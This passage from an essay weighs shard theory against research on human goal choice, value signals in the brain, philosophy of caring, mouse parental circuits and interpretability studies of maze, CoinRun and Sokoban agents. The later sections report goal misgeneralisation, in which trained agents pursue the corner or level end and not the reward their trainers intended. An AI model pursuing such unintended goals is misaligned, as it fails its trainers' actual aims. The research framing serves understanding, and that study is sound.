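Here A is the value of the current goal minus that of the best alternative, β sets how much this difference matters, and s combines the cost of switching with any attachment the person has built up. If s and β are both 1, a person keeps a goal 73% of the time when the best alternative is equally good, and 62% of the time when it is half a unit better. This inertia, like the filter Bratman and his co-authors proposed, saves a person from reconsidering every decision.

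Past reward is unlikely to be the only source of goals, since a habit formed by reward could not explain why someone takes up the violin. Oudeyer, Collins and co-authors had 175 people choose their own goals in a task, to test whether people favour goals on which they expect to make progress, even before their performance has improved.

### The options that come to mind

The same division of labour may apply to ordinary options. A person deciding what to cook could choose among thousands of dishes, but only a few occur to her. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) propose that dishes come to mind according to their general value, a stored average of how good each dish was on past occasions. She then works out how well each of those few would suit tonight.

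They first simulated the advantage of this arrangement. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in the current situation takes 1 unit, and performing one takes 25. If the agent evaluates every action, it can choose the best one but act only once. If it relies on stored values alone, it can act 41 times but will often choose badly. If it evaluates five candidates each time, it can act 34 times. Whenever an action's general value was an imperfect guide to its value in the current situation, the agent earned the most by considering between 2 and 12 candidates. It also did much better when it used stored values to select the candidates than when it drew them at random.

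To test whether people choose this way, the researchers needed a situation in which the two kinds of value would differ. They asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had crossed their minds, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each dish in general and how good it would be that night. The analysis covered 185 people.

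| Dishes that came to mind | Above the midpoint | Below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| General liking | 66% | 13% |
| Suitability that night | 49% | 33% |

In nine experiments with 3,972 participants, Morris and colleagues found that people thought of options according to their general value, then chose among them according to their value in the situation. For dishes, general liking predicted which ones came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability for the situation did, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16.

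The dinner study has weaknesses. People had to remember what they had thought of, and they probably cook the dishes they like more often, so familiarity could bring those dishes to mind without any stored value. Morris and colleagues accept that memory also plays a part, for instance when someone tries to think of dry foods. As separate evidence that value matters, they cite a 2017 study in which patients with damage to a brain region crucial for storing values had trouble generating options.

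This arrangement would be a shortcut for an explicit maximiser, and would sometimes miss the best option. It is also close to the source of suggestions missing from Turner's planning program, but it doesn't fully match shard theory, which holds that the current situation determines which values are active and so which plans come to mind. In the dinner study, people kept thinking of foods they generally liked even though the situation ruled many of them out. The prospect of dinner evidently brought food to mind, but the finer details of the situation had most of their effect later, when people chose.

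### Does the brain use one scale of value?

Once a few options have come to mind, a person has to choose one. In the standard economic account, the brain does this by giving each option a number on a single scale and picking the highest. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) calls this common scale a central axiom of economic models, and describes the excitement when neuroscientists began to find brain signals that varied with value.

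Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the best-known example in 2006. They recorded from neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the animals chose between juices. Experimenters can infer the juices' relative value from these choices. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, it values a drop of grape as much as three of apple. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that this line of research found cells that encoded the value of one of the juices on offer, others that encoded which juice the monkey chose, and others that encoded the value of the chosen juice, whichever it was. A circuit for comparing values would need these quantities.

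Human brain scans provide similar evidence. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) reports that activity in overlapping regions reflects how much people value money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes, and that activity in one area follows the rate at which a person will trade money for the sight of an attractive face. The paper goes on to question the idea of a common scale.

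Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain does not normally choose by computing economic values, though they accept that it can when necessary. A thirsty person choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to put a number on either. Hayden and Niv think many real choices are more like this one than like a choice between an orange and an apple. If two options are nearly equal, a person can pick at random or repeat an earlier choice.

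Part of their case is that value is hard to measure. Researchers infer it from choices, but choices also reflect attention, a tendency to press the same button again, and how the experimenter asks the question. If researchers explain every shift in preference as a change in value, then value adds nothing to an explanation based on recent events and choices. And a neuron whose activity rises with value might instead be signalling attention, vigour or a planned movement, since these tend to rise with value too.

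Hayden and Niv also describe ways to choose without values. One heuristic compares gambles one feature at a time, much as take-the-best checks clues. It reproduces the pattern of choices in Allais's problem and some cases in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The brain could also learn without storing an estimate of what each choice is worth. After a reward, it could directly strengthen the tendency to make the rewarded choice in that situation, as policy-gradient methods do in an artificial network.

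Some experiments on learning fit poorly with a single stable scale. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed data from 800 people who had learned to choose within fixed pairs of symbols. The worse symbol in one pair paid 10 points a quarter of the time, or 2.5 on average. The better symbol in another pair paid 1 point three-quarters of the time, or 0.75 on average. When these two symbols later appeared together, people chose the one worth 2.5 only 42% of the time. Molinaro and Collins explain this by supposing that people also find it rewarding to achieve their goal of picking the best symbol available:

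experienced reward = ω × goal achieved + (1 − ω) × points,

where "goal achieved" is 1 or 0 and ω averaged 0.56. This model described more participants than any of its rivals, though only about a third of them. It still gives each symbol a number, so the result counts against a stable scale of points and not against scores as such.

Correlations between neural activity and values cannot settle whether the brain uses the values to choose, but interventions might. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites experiments in which electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex causally linked the values encoded there to choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) also defend a causal role for the region in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect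 economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off one part of the region left choices unchanged. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the results of damaging or inactivating the region as conflicting, and notes that several other regions also carry value signals and influence decisions. The stimulation results make it hard to dismiss these signals as a by-product of choice, at least in animals choosing between drinks, but they do not show that the same scale covers friendship, money and honesty.

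If Padoa-Schioppa is right, a person choosing between two dinners may come close to scoring each one and picking the one with the higher score. On Hayden and Niv's view, such choices often involve no scores, and a utility function only describes people as if they used them. Both views concern options already under consideration, so neither implies that people compare every plan open to them. An agent with contextual values could choose with or without scores, and Turner's own program does compare scores.

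### How well does shard theory fit?

Lawrence Chan left it to specialists to judge whether shard theory describes human values well. The experiments on goals and options support the theory's central mechanism, in which past rewards influence what a planner works on, but they give less support to its account of what else guides the planner.

The most serious gap is top-down control, in which a goal or instruction held in mind determines which learned responses have an effect. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* (2020) describes a long-standing family of models in which the prefrontal cortex keeps such information active and uses it to bias processing elsewhere in the brain, which lets a person override a habit. *What's the Goal?* defines a goal as whatever determines which lower-level processes of learning and decision apply. In Ballard's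 task, a symbol was enough to make people ignore colour and attend to motion. In the dinner study, people took account of a doctor's orders they had only just read, with no history of reward for following them.

A shard theorist can reply that Turner's definition of a mental context includes what the agent remembers and what it is halfway through planning, so an instruction held in mind is part of the context that triggers a value. This makes the theory consistent with top-down control, but much of the explanation then depends on the planner and the world model, which the theory takes for granted. It also makes "context" so broad that almost any change in behaviour could be attributed to a change of context.

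Stored values for actions also make it hard to apply a lesson from one context in another. In the redesigned two-step task, people began each trial from one of two starting points that led to the same later states. After a win, stored values would improve choices only from the starting point used in that trial. A planner recognises that the two are equivalent and applies the lesson to both, and people who planned more earned more. People also learn a great deal by imitation and from what others tell them. Someone can give up meat after reading a book, without first being rewarded for refusing a steak.

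An experiment that Kool and colleagues describe may help explain Udell's puzzle about older people who learn from mistakes made long before. Participants first learned that action A led to one state and action B to another, and that A paid more. Later, starting directly from those two states, they learned that the state B led to was better. When they faced the original choice again, they chose B more often than before, even though the experimenters had told them that only the first choice would now earn money. Neither simple model-free learning nor planning predicts this shift, but it would make sense if people replay imagined sequences of events and update their stored values from them. The shift was larger when people had a short rest before the final phase, and smaller when they had a distracting task while learning about the two states.

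Someone who thinks over an old mistake could change her values in the same way, without any new external reward. This would remove a difficulty for shard theory but weaken one of its claims, because if imagined events can reshape values, a person's values depend on what she believes and thinks about as well as her history of rewards.

Values also seem less neatly separated by situation than the theory's simplest examples suggest. In *Cross-Context Value Dynamics*, Elbersgerd, Moneta and Schuck (2025) reanalysed data from a task in which 37 people chose between moving patterns. On each trial, a cue told them whether colour or direction of motion would determine the reward. They chose correctly about 90% of the time, but were slower and less accurate when the irrelevant feature favoured the other pattern. Their reaction times also suggested that each reward slightly changed the values they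 attached to features, partly depending on the reward the irrelevant feature would have given. A contextual value may therefore keep influencing choice and learning when the situation calls for a different one.

These experiments show that reward can shape which goals and options a person considers, but not that a lasting concern for a friend or a principle develops through the same process. They lasted hours or days and mostly used money, points or imagined meals, and none were designed to test shard theory.

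## What does it take, in a mind or a brain, to care about something?

People in these experiments pursued a goal for a few hours or days, whereas concern for a friend can last for decades and aims at the friend's good. Such concern takes more than decisions that reliably depend on how an agent represents someone. A hired killer's decisions depend on where he believes his victim is, but he does not act for her good, as her father does. Philosophers disagree about what has to be true of a mind for it to care in this fuller sense.

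### Persistence, emotion or reward

Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, distinguished caring from desire by how each relates to time. A desire has "no inherent persistence" (quoted in Rousse, 2016, *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*), so a person can want something for only a moment. People who care about something see themselves as having a future in which it will still matter to them. They try to promote its good, organise their activities around it, and suffer when it does badly. Rousse borrows an example to show how caring differs from having a goal. An academic who wants tenure can get it and put the goal behind her, but being a teacher gives her things to do for as long as she cares about it. A contextual value could likewise give a planner one subgoal after another.

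Frankfurt's description of caring doesn't require an overall score. He wrote, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005), that caring has less to do with feelings or opinions than with "more or less stable motivational structures" that guide and limit a person's conduct. But he added a demanding condition, that caring depends on our capacity to have attitudes about our own attitudes, such as wanting a desire to continue. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Reasons of Love* reports his example of someone who wants an ice cream for the pleasure of eating it but doesn't care about it.

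Jaworska (2007), in *Caring and Internality*, rejects this condition because young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things. Packard (2023), in *Marginal Agents*, recounts Jaworska's example of Mrs Rogoff, a proud cook who developed dementia in her early eighties. Mrs Rogoff became upset whenever her housekeeper took over the cooking, so the housekeeper found small kitchen jobs for her. Jaworska holds that caring consists of emotions tied to how its object fares. A woman who cares about her father is glad when he succeeds and sad when he suffers, and his importance to her supports stable plans concerning him. A defender of Frankfurt could answer that Mrs Rogoff's pride was left over from years when she could reflect on it, but that wouldn't explain how a toddler can care.

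If Jaworska is right, an agent without emotions can't care. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?* (2014) draws this conclusion, attributing caring to dogs and cats but not to missiles and computers. Whether a machine could meet this requirement depends on what counts as an emotion. If an emotion has to be felt, we may never know whether an artificial agent has any. If it only has to direct attention and plans according to how something is faring, a machine could in principle have emotions, and researchers have found representations of emotion in language models. *Five Theses About Caring* also accepts that animals can care, but argues that caring is neither an emotion nor reducible to desire.

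In 2004 the philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed a theory of desire based on how the brain learns from reward. On this theory, a woman wants her son to recover if her brain treats his recovery as a reward, meaning that representing it helps to drive the brain's learning signal. The desire usually moves her to act and makes her happy when he gets better, but Schroeder regards these as effects of the desire, not the desire itself. His theory assumes that many different things can drive the learning signal, which is a weaker assumption than that the brain compares all its options on a common scale.

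Shard theory also gives reward a central role, but it holds that what someone wants depends on the circuits that reward has strengthened in the past, whereas Schroeder thinks it depends on what drives the reward signal now. Suppose a former smoker's hand still goes to his pocket after meals, although cigarettes no longer give him any reward. Schroeder would call this a habit without a desire, while a shard theorist could call it a surviving part of the value he placed on smoking. The two theories agree more often than this example suggests, because a thought that has often preceded reward can come to drive the reward signal itself.

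### Wanting a person to be well and wanting to feel good

Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment is the best-known argument that people want things other than reward, even if reward is involved in every desire. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Once inside, they would believe it was all really happening. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not just to have the experience of it.

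Suppose the machine offers a mother a lifetime of believing that her daughter is thriving, while the real daughter grows up neglected. The mother predicts that she would feel wonderful and her daughter would suffer. If she refuses, the prediction about her daughter has outweighed the prediction about her own feelings. She may refuse partly because the thought of abandoning her daughter makes her feel terrible now, but she still isn't choosing whatever will make her feel best. Evaluation-child, who wanted high ratings more than good work, would have accepted the equivalent offer.

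The fact that many people refuse to plug in is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine and could now leave. Nearly half of those who were told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore come from not wanting to give up a familiar life. But the distinction between the two objects of concern doesn't depend on how many people would refuse. One mother who refused for her daughter's sake would be enough to show that people can care about something other than their own experiences.

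Refusing the machine doesn't prove that someone cares about another person's good, either. *On Being Attached* (Wonderly, 2016) describes Olivia, who is obsessed with her colleague Tim and sabotages his application to a college in another state because she "needs him around". Olivia would want the real Tim, not a simulation, but she wants him for the sense of security he gives her. Wonderly calls this attachment and distinguishes it from caring, though most people who love someone have both. A two-year-old who won't accept an identical replacement for his blanket is attached to it, but he isn't concerned for its welfare.

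### Love without calculation

In 1984 the philosopher Peter Railton described why a caring person who calculated how much good each act would do could still seem to love someone in a strange way. A friend praises John for how well he looks after his wife, Anne. John explains that people should help where they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else's. Anne might well be hurt to hear this, since John seems to look after her because she is the person he is best placed to help.

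Railton contrasts him with Juan, who looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. Juan doesn't ask whether each kindness is the best use of his time, but he would try to change how he lives if he came to think it was morally indefensible. This readiness to change works rather like the override that Bratman and his co-authors gave their robot, because it lets him act without deliberating until something goes wrong.

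The drawback becomes clear when Linda, who works in another city, is feeling low. Juan could pay for an extra visit or give the money to a charity that would dig a well for a village. The well might do more good. Railton, who believed that morality is a matter of bringing about the best consequences, accepted that the visit could then be the wrong act. But Juan might do more good over his life with a character that leads him to visit than with one that would let him stay away. Railton thus judges the disposition and not each decision, much as bounded optimality is a standard for the program. Someone like Juan can love without calculating at every step, but a defender of maximising can still use expected good as the standard for what sort of person to be.

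According to one philosophical argument, caring can also influence a choice before anyone weighs the options, by shaping how an agent divides the world into possibilities. For example, a woman who grew up keeping Jewish dietary law and later became an atheist might still ask herself whether to have meat or dairy for lunch, even though her beliefs and feelings are now secular. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different meal.

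The argument's first premise is that such divisions carry information about values. Suppose three robots work in a hedge maze. One trims the hedges and has to represent their height, one finds its way through and needs a floor plan, and one clears the paths and needs the weight of each obstacle. Anyone who saw only the categories could guess which robot had which job. An engineer chose those categories to suit the robots' goals, so they merely reflect the goals. People's categories also come from their language, their culture and their own past. In one experiment cited as evidence, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when something changed direction, in line with how the two languages describe motion. The argument's conclusion is that a person's categories are part of what she values, and that the woman is ambivalent about the old rules.

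An opponent could say that she has simply kept an outdated habit of thought. If so, she needs new categories, whereas if she is ambivalent, she could also reconsider her explicit values. The argument's author knew of no experiment on whether abandoned values survive like this, so the example is only plausible. Still, the simpler point that categories affect choices is hard to deny. Someone who wants to protect birds but sorts windows into single- and double-glazed will never compare the visible coatings that would help birds most. An explicit maximiser with the same categories would make the same mistake, because it can only compare the options in its small world.

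### Parental care in mice

Parental care in mice is the best-understood biological case of something like caring. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while virgin females, mothers and fathers usually look after them. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to neurons that produce the signalling molecule galanin and sit in the medial preoptic area, a small region at the base of the brain. Some of these neurons were active when males or females cared for pups, and others were active during mating.

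When the researchers then killed the galanin neurons, both males and females became much worse at caring for pups, and the males' mating suffered too. In virgin males, they made the neurons sensitive to light and switched them on through an optical fibre. The males stopped attacking pups and began to groom them. Virgin males with a genetic defect in the organ that detects pheromones also looked after pups, so the capacity for care must exist even in males that normally attack.

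Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues found in 2018 that separate groups of galanin neurons in mice send signals to different parts of the brain. Stimulating the connection to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps to control movement, increased grooming. Stimulating the connection to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups, but it didn't increase how much they cared for the pups once they got there. Stimulating a third connection, to the medial amygdala, reduced their interest in other adults.

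These interventions show that care can consist of separable parts, each with its own influence on behaviour. Turner's account of a value for candy describes a similar bundle of rules, but the mouse circuit develops largely without learning. The experiments don't show that mice choose without scores. The connection to the dopamine neurons may well make pups more rewarding, and the mouse could still compare that reward with others.

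Human parents do much that these circuits don't explain. A laboratory mouse will usually retrieve another mother's pups as well as her own, so she cares for pups in general. A ewe, by contrast, learns the smell of her lamb within hours of giving birth and then rejects other lambs. Children also become attached to particular individuals. According to the psychologists John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth, whose work Wonderly describes, infants between about six months and two years old bond with a main caregiver whom nobody else can fully replace. The galanin neurons alone also couldn't explain why a father opens a savings account for a newborn's education. He needs a world model that extends eighteen years ahead, a planner that can act on it, and something that connects both to his concern for the child.

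Learning affects parental care even in mice. In 2021 Ioana Carcea, Robert Froemke and colleagues found that virgin females who watched through a clear barrier as a mother retrieved her pups later began to retrieve pups themselves. An opaque barrier prevented this. The learning depended on neurons that produce the hormone oxytocin.

### What could the genome specify?

According to shard theory, the genome can specify only rewards, learning rules and a few reactions to stimuli. Turner's main argument is that the brain learns its concepts. Each person's concept of "my daughter" develops in a different pattern of connections, so the genes can't specify how to wire a drive to it. They can only wire drives to things recognisable in advance, such as a sweet taste.

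Steven Byrnes's theory seems to allow for much more innate content than shard theory does. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which contains innate circuits and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his 2022 summary of shard theory, Lawrence Chan wrote that Byrnes's steering subsystem contained hardcoded social instincts and complex drives such as disgust and awe. In shard theory, by contrast, a baby has to learn even to listen to authority.

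Byrnes replied that this contrast was confused, because he more or less agreed that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions can be hardcoded. He divided disgust into an innate part, a part in the learned world model, and a learned predictor that triggers disgust in response to thoughts. The predictor's output goes to an innate system in the brainstem, which also receives tastes and smells directly, so rotten food can disgust someone who has never learned anything about it. Byrnes was less sure about authority. He thought some simple innate reactions probably contribute to status hierarchies, but a child could learn without any special help from her genes not to provoke someone who will beat her up.

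Learned predictors are also his solution to Turner's problem. Suppose an innate circuit detects a crude sign that another person is present, such as the outline of a face or the sound of a voice. Let s be 1 when it detects one and 0 when it doesn't. A predictor that receives the cortex's activity produces an estimate p. With each observation, p moves a fixed fraction of the way towards s, just as a stored value moves towards the latest reward. If the fraction is 0.2 and p starts at 0, p rises to 0.2 after the child first sees her grandmother's face, to 0.36 after the second time, and to about 0.89 after the tenth. When the child later thinks about her grandmother while alone, much of the same cortical activity returns, so the predictor sends the steering subsystem a signal that the thought is about a person. This connects an innate circuit to a learned concept without the genome specifying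 where in the cortex the concept will be.

The rule would undo this learning if the circuit treated every absence of a face as evidence. A single thought about the absent grandmother would reduce p from 0.89 to 0.71. Byrnes therefore proposes that the steering subsystem can defer to a predictor by using p in place of s. The rule then has no error to correct, so p stays the same until a clear innate signal overrides it.

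In a 2024 sketch of human social instincts, Byrnes applied this idea to compassion. Other predictors learn from a person's own pain and distress. Her concept of distress also covers other people, so thinking about a friend's distress briefly activates these predictors. The steering subsystem then receives two signals at once, one for "this is about a person" and one for "distress", and an innate circuit makes the thought unpleasant. If the distressed person is an enemy, the circuit can make the thought pleasant instead. In 2025 he called the resulting motivation "sympathy reward" and distinguished it from "approval reward", which comes from believing that other people think well of us.

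This proposal would help to explain the father's savings account. If imagining his daughter's future can be rewarding or unpleasant, then reward can shape his long-term plans for her even while she is asleep in another room. It would also explain why a mother might find the idea of the experience machine horrible when she has to choose. But people have a reason to stop thinking an unpleasant thought, and Byrnes connects the same mechanism with dehumanising those who suffer. The proposal is a hypothesis about what the circuits do, and nobody has identified all of them in a human brain.

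After Byrnes's correction, he and the shard theorists disagree mainly about how many innate reactions there are and how specialised they are. The mouse experiments favour a fairly specialised set, because a virgin male that starts grooming pups when experimenters switch on a light has had no chance to learn that grooming them is rewarding. Human parents might rely more on learning, but it would be surprising if humans had lost such circuits altogether.

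Research on helping in rodents supports the same conclusion. In 2021 Ye Emily Wu, Weizhe Hong and colleagues reported that mice groom companions after a stressful experience, and that the grooming calms them. Neurons in the medial amygdala promoted the grooming through their connections to the medial preoptic area, the region that contains the parental galanin neurons. In 2025 two research groups reported that mice intensely groomed the face of an unconscious companion. In one of the studies, the mice also bit the companion's mouth and pulled its tongue, which helped to open its airway. Mice responded this way more to companions they knew, so learning affects whom they help.

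In *Caring animals and care ethics*, Wrage (2022) argues that some animals behave morally because they have empathic care for others. The mice might be an example, but the smell of a stressed mouse is enough to increase grooming, so the helper could be responding to the smell without representing how its companion is doing. Experimenters would have to distinguish these two explanations, for instance by giving the helper reason to expect that a companion that smells normal is in trouble.

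Even an innate concern may be open to revision. Frankfurt later argued that our most basic commitments, such as the love of living, are biologically fixed and that questions of justification don't arise for them. He came to this view because he saw a circularity in asking what is important to us, since we already need some standard of importance to answer. The philosopher Richard Moran replied, in a review that Rousse quotes, that the inquiry only needs a provisional starting point. Scientists begin with beliefs they haven't yet tested, and later give some of them up. In the same way, someone who begins with an inborn preference for her own family can use her sense of fairness to limit it, and her experience of family life to question what she had thought was fair.

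## Do trained game-playing networks plan, follow rules of thumb, or both?

Researchers can study learned values more directly in game-playing neural networks than in people, because they can read and change a network's activations, the numbers it computes to turn an observation into an action. Such experiments can help show whether a network chooses actions by working out where they lead, by applying rules to the current situation, or by doing both.

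### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained several networks to steer a virtual mouse from the bottom left of a maze to a piece of cheese, with a reward of 10 for reaching it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Alex Turner supervised. While this network was being trained, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so it chooses each step using only the current image of the maze.

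When the researchers put the cheese in other places, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right. In some mazes it reached neither. To find out what made the difference, Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when

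- the cheese was close to the top-right corner in a straight line,
- the cheese was few steps from the fork, and
- the cheese was close to the fork in a straight line.

Walls can make cheese that looks close a long walk away, so an agent that only wanted its reward soon would go by the number of steps and would not show the third effect. Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project began, according to the researchers' original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). He expected it because shard theory predicts that situations trigger a value when they resemble those in which the value earned reward. Critics of the theory had asked for advance predictions of this kind. But the effect is the least secure of the three. Mini and colleagues fitted the same model to 13 networks whose training had confined the cheese to areas of different sizes.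 The other two effects appeared in all 13, and this one in nine.

Langosco and colleagues described a simpler case in 2022. They trained an agent on levels of CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran straight past it to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something its trainers did not intend. Running to the end had always earned the reward in training, so the agent was never rewarded more for seeking the coin than for running to the end.

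In the 5×5 maze, by contrast, a mouse that went to the corner and stopped would usually miss the cheese. A commenter on the original post argues that the network therefore can't have learned the corner as a goal that maximises reward in training, and must have learned several partial goals. The commenter thinks this refutes very confident claims that training selects whatever goal earns the most reward. Another reader replies that hardly anyone believes those claims without qualification, since they imply that training would always select a network that memorised its training data.

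### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that works like a coarse map of the maze. The researchers moved the cheese around and found 11 channels in which the high values followed it. They then copied the activations in these channels from a run on one maze into a run on another. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying the cheese's position, though they carry a little other information too.

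Next, the researchers wrote in false cheese positions by raising a single activation out of the 32,768 in that part of the network. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets near the usual route to the top right. One of the researchers guessed that edits of about 11 activations succeed half the time for targets in the top left of the largest mazes and 14% of the time for targets in the bottom right. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit, so the network must have other circuits for finding cheese.

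The team also weakened the pursuit of cheese. They recorded the network's activations for a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations as the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and went towards the corner. Adding the difference instead had no effect. A similar edit made the mouse more inclined to go to the corner, and both edits still worked when combined.

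The result for cheese may be lopsided because subtracting the difference hides the cheese from the rest of the network, while adding it only repeats information the network already has. This explanation supports a reader who asked why the researchers described a channel as part of the network's motivation, when it might encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers answered that any motivation consists of such mechanical parts, and that "cheese-seeking motivation" means a circuit that draws the mouse to wherever the cheese seems to be. Another said that different channels seem to start the pursuit under slightly different conditions.

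Changing a belief is not the same as changing a value. But the edits do show that the network's choices depend on how it represents the cheese, as the working definition of caring requires. They do not explain why cheese attracts the mouse, or how that attraction combines with the pull of the corner.

The best evidence that the network has separate goals is that the researchers could weaken one and leave the other working. But *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) found that many channels in the network's last convolutional layer act as instructions to move up, down, left or right. These lead to the cheese when it is in its familiar region, but often to the top right when it is elsewhere. The network might therefore have a single route-finding process that breaks down in unfamiliar mazes, rather than two competing goals.

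One small network can show that training on reward sometimes produces influences that depend on the situation, but it can't show how common this is, particularly as the researchers chose this network because they knew it sometimes ignored the cheese. Its structure also preserves a map of the maze, so a goal has an identifiable location, which isn't true of honesty or friendship. Most importantly, the network has no memory, so it can't carry a plan from one step to the next. Shard theory's account of purposeful action depends on values that influence a planner, and testing that requires a network that plans.

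### Plans in a network that nobody programmed to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays it well. Its three layers run three times before each move, and it keeps a memory between moves. Its trainers used model-free reinforcement learning and gave it no planning algorithm or world model. Yet it solves more puzzles if it has extra time before its first move, as we would expect if it were planning.

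Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this type. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that a plan might consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever.

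To test the guess, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from activations. For each square, a probe received the 32 activations at the matching place in one layer and computed a score for each of the five possible answers:

score for answer k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe learns for that answer. The probes predicted the player's future moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

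The routes changed as the network computed. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, several at a time. In some puzzles, the network first formed a direct route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves, the decoded plan predicted the player's later actions steadily better. The evidence that the network evaluates plans comes mostly from such examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network has plans.

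The researchers tested whether the plans affect behaviour by editing the network's activations. Adding w_k to the activations at a square raises the probe's score for answer k by w_k · w_k, so they could write "never" on some squares and a chosen direction on another. They built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the network took the short route. The table shows how often the edits made it solve the puzzle by the long route, compared with adding random vectors of similar size.

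| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, learned weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the research on people, "model-free" described choosing by stored values instead of planning. The Sokoban network shows that a model-free training method can produce an agent that plans, so knowing how an agent learned is not enough to tell how it decides.

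### How the network builds a plan

Probes show that a plan exists but not what produces it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The researchers could read the plan directly from certain channels of the network's memory, which they called path channels. Each main path channel stands for one direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that the player will push a box on that square to the right.

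The network has 96 memory channels, 59 of which are path channels. When the researchers erased the information these 59 carried over from earlier moves, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The plan grows through plan-extension kernels, small grids of learned weights that the network applies at every square. Suppose that a target is two squares to the right of a box and two squares below it. The process runs roughly as follows:

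1. The network detects the box and the target, and activates short pieces of route next to each.
2. The kernels extend each piece by a square or so at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. They extend a route straight ahead more strongly than they start a turn.
3. Walls, targets and other boxes produce negative values, which stop a route from running through them. If a route leads to a dead end, the kernels carry the negative values back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
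4. Two routes now connect the box to the target, one going right first and the other going down first. Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so whichever is slightly stronger on the box's square soon eliminates the other.

To confirm the last step, the researchers gave the network a puzzle with two equally good routes and removed the connections between its "down" and "right" channels. Both routes then stayed active. Strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4 enabled the network to solve a 40×40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. Four other networks that they trained separately had the same kind of kernels and the same competition between directions.

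The kernels contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box will be after a push. Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the path channels to a value function, because targets spread positive values along a route and obstacles spread negative ones. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimiser, a 2019 term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

Unlike a value function, the path channels don't hold lower values for longer routes, even though each move reduced the network's reward by 0.1 in training and the network does prefer short routes. Routes grow only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the other. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The network doesn't come to prefer the shorter route by subtracting a penalty for every step, though an observer could describe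 it that way. Its method is closer to Simon's satisficing, except that the network can still revise its choice.

### Look-ahead in chess

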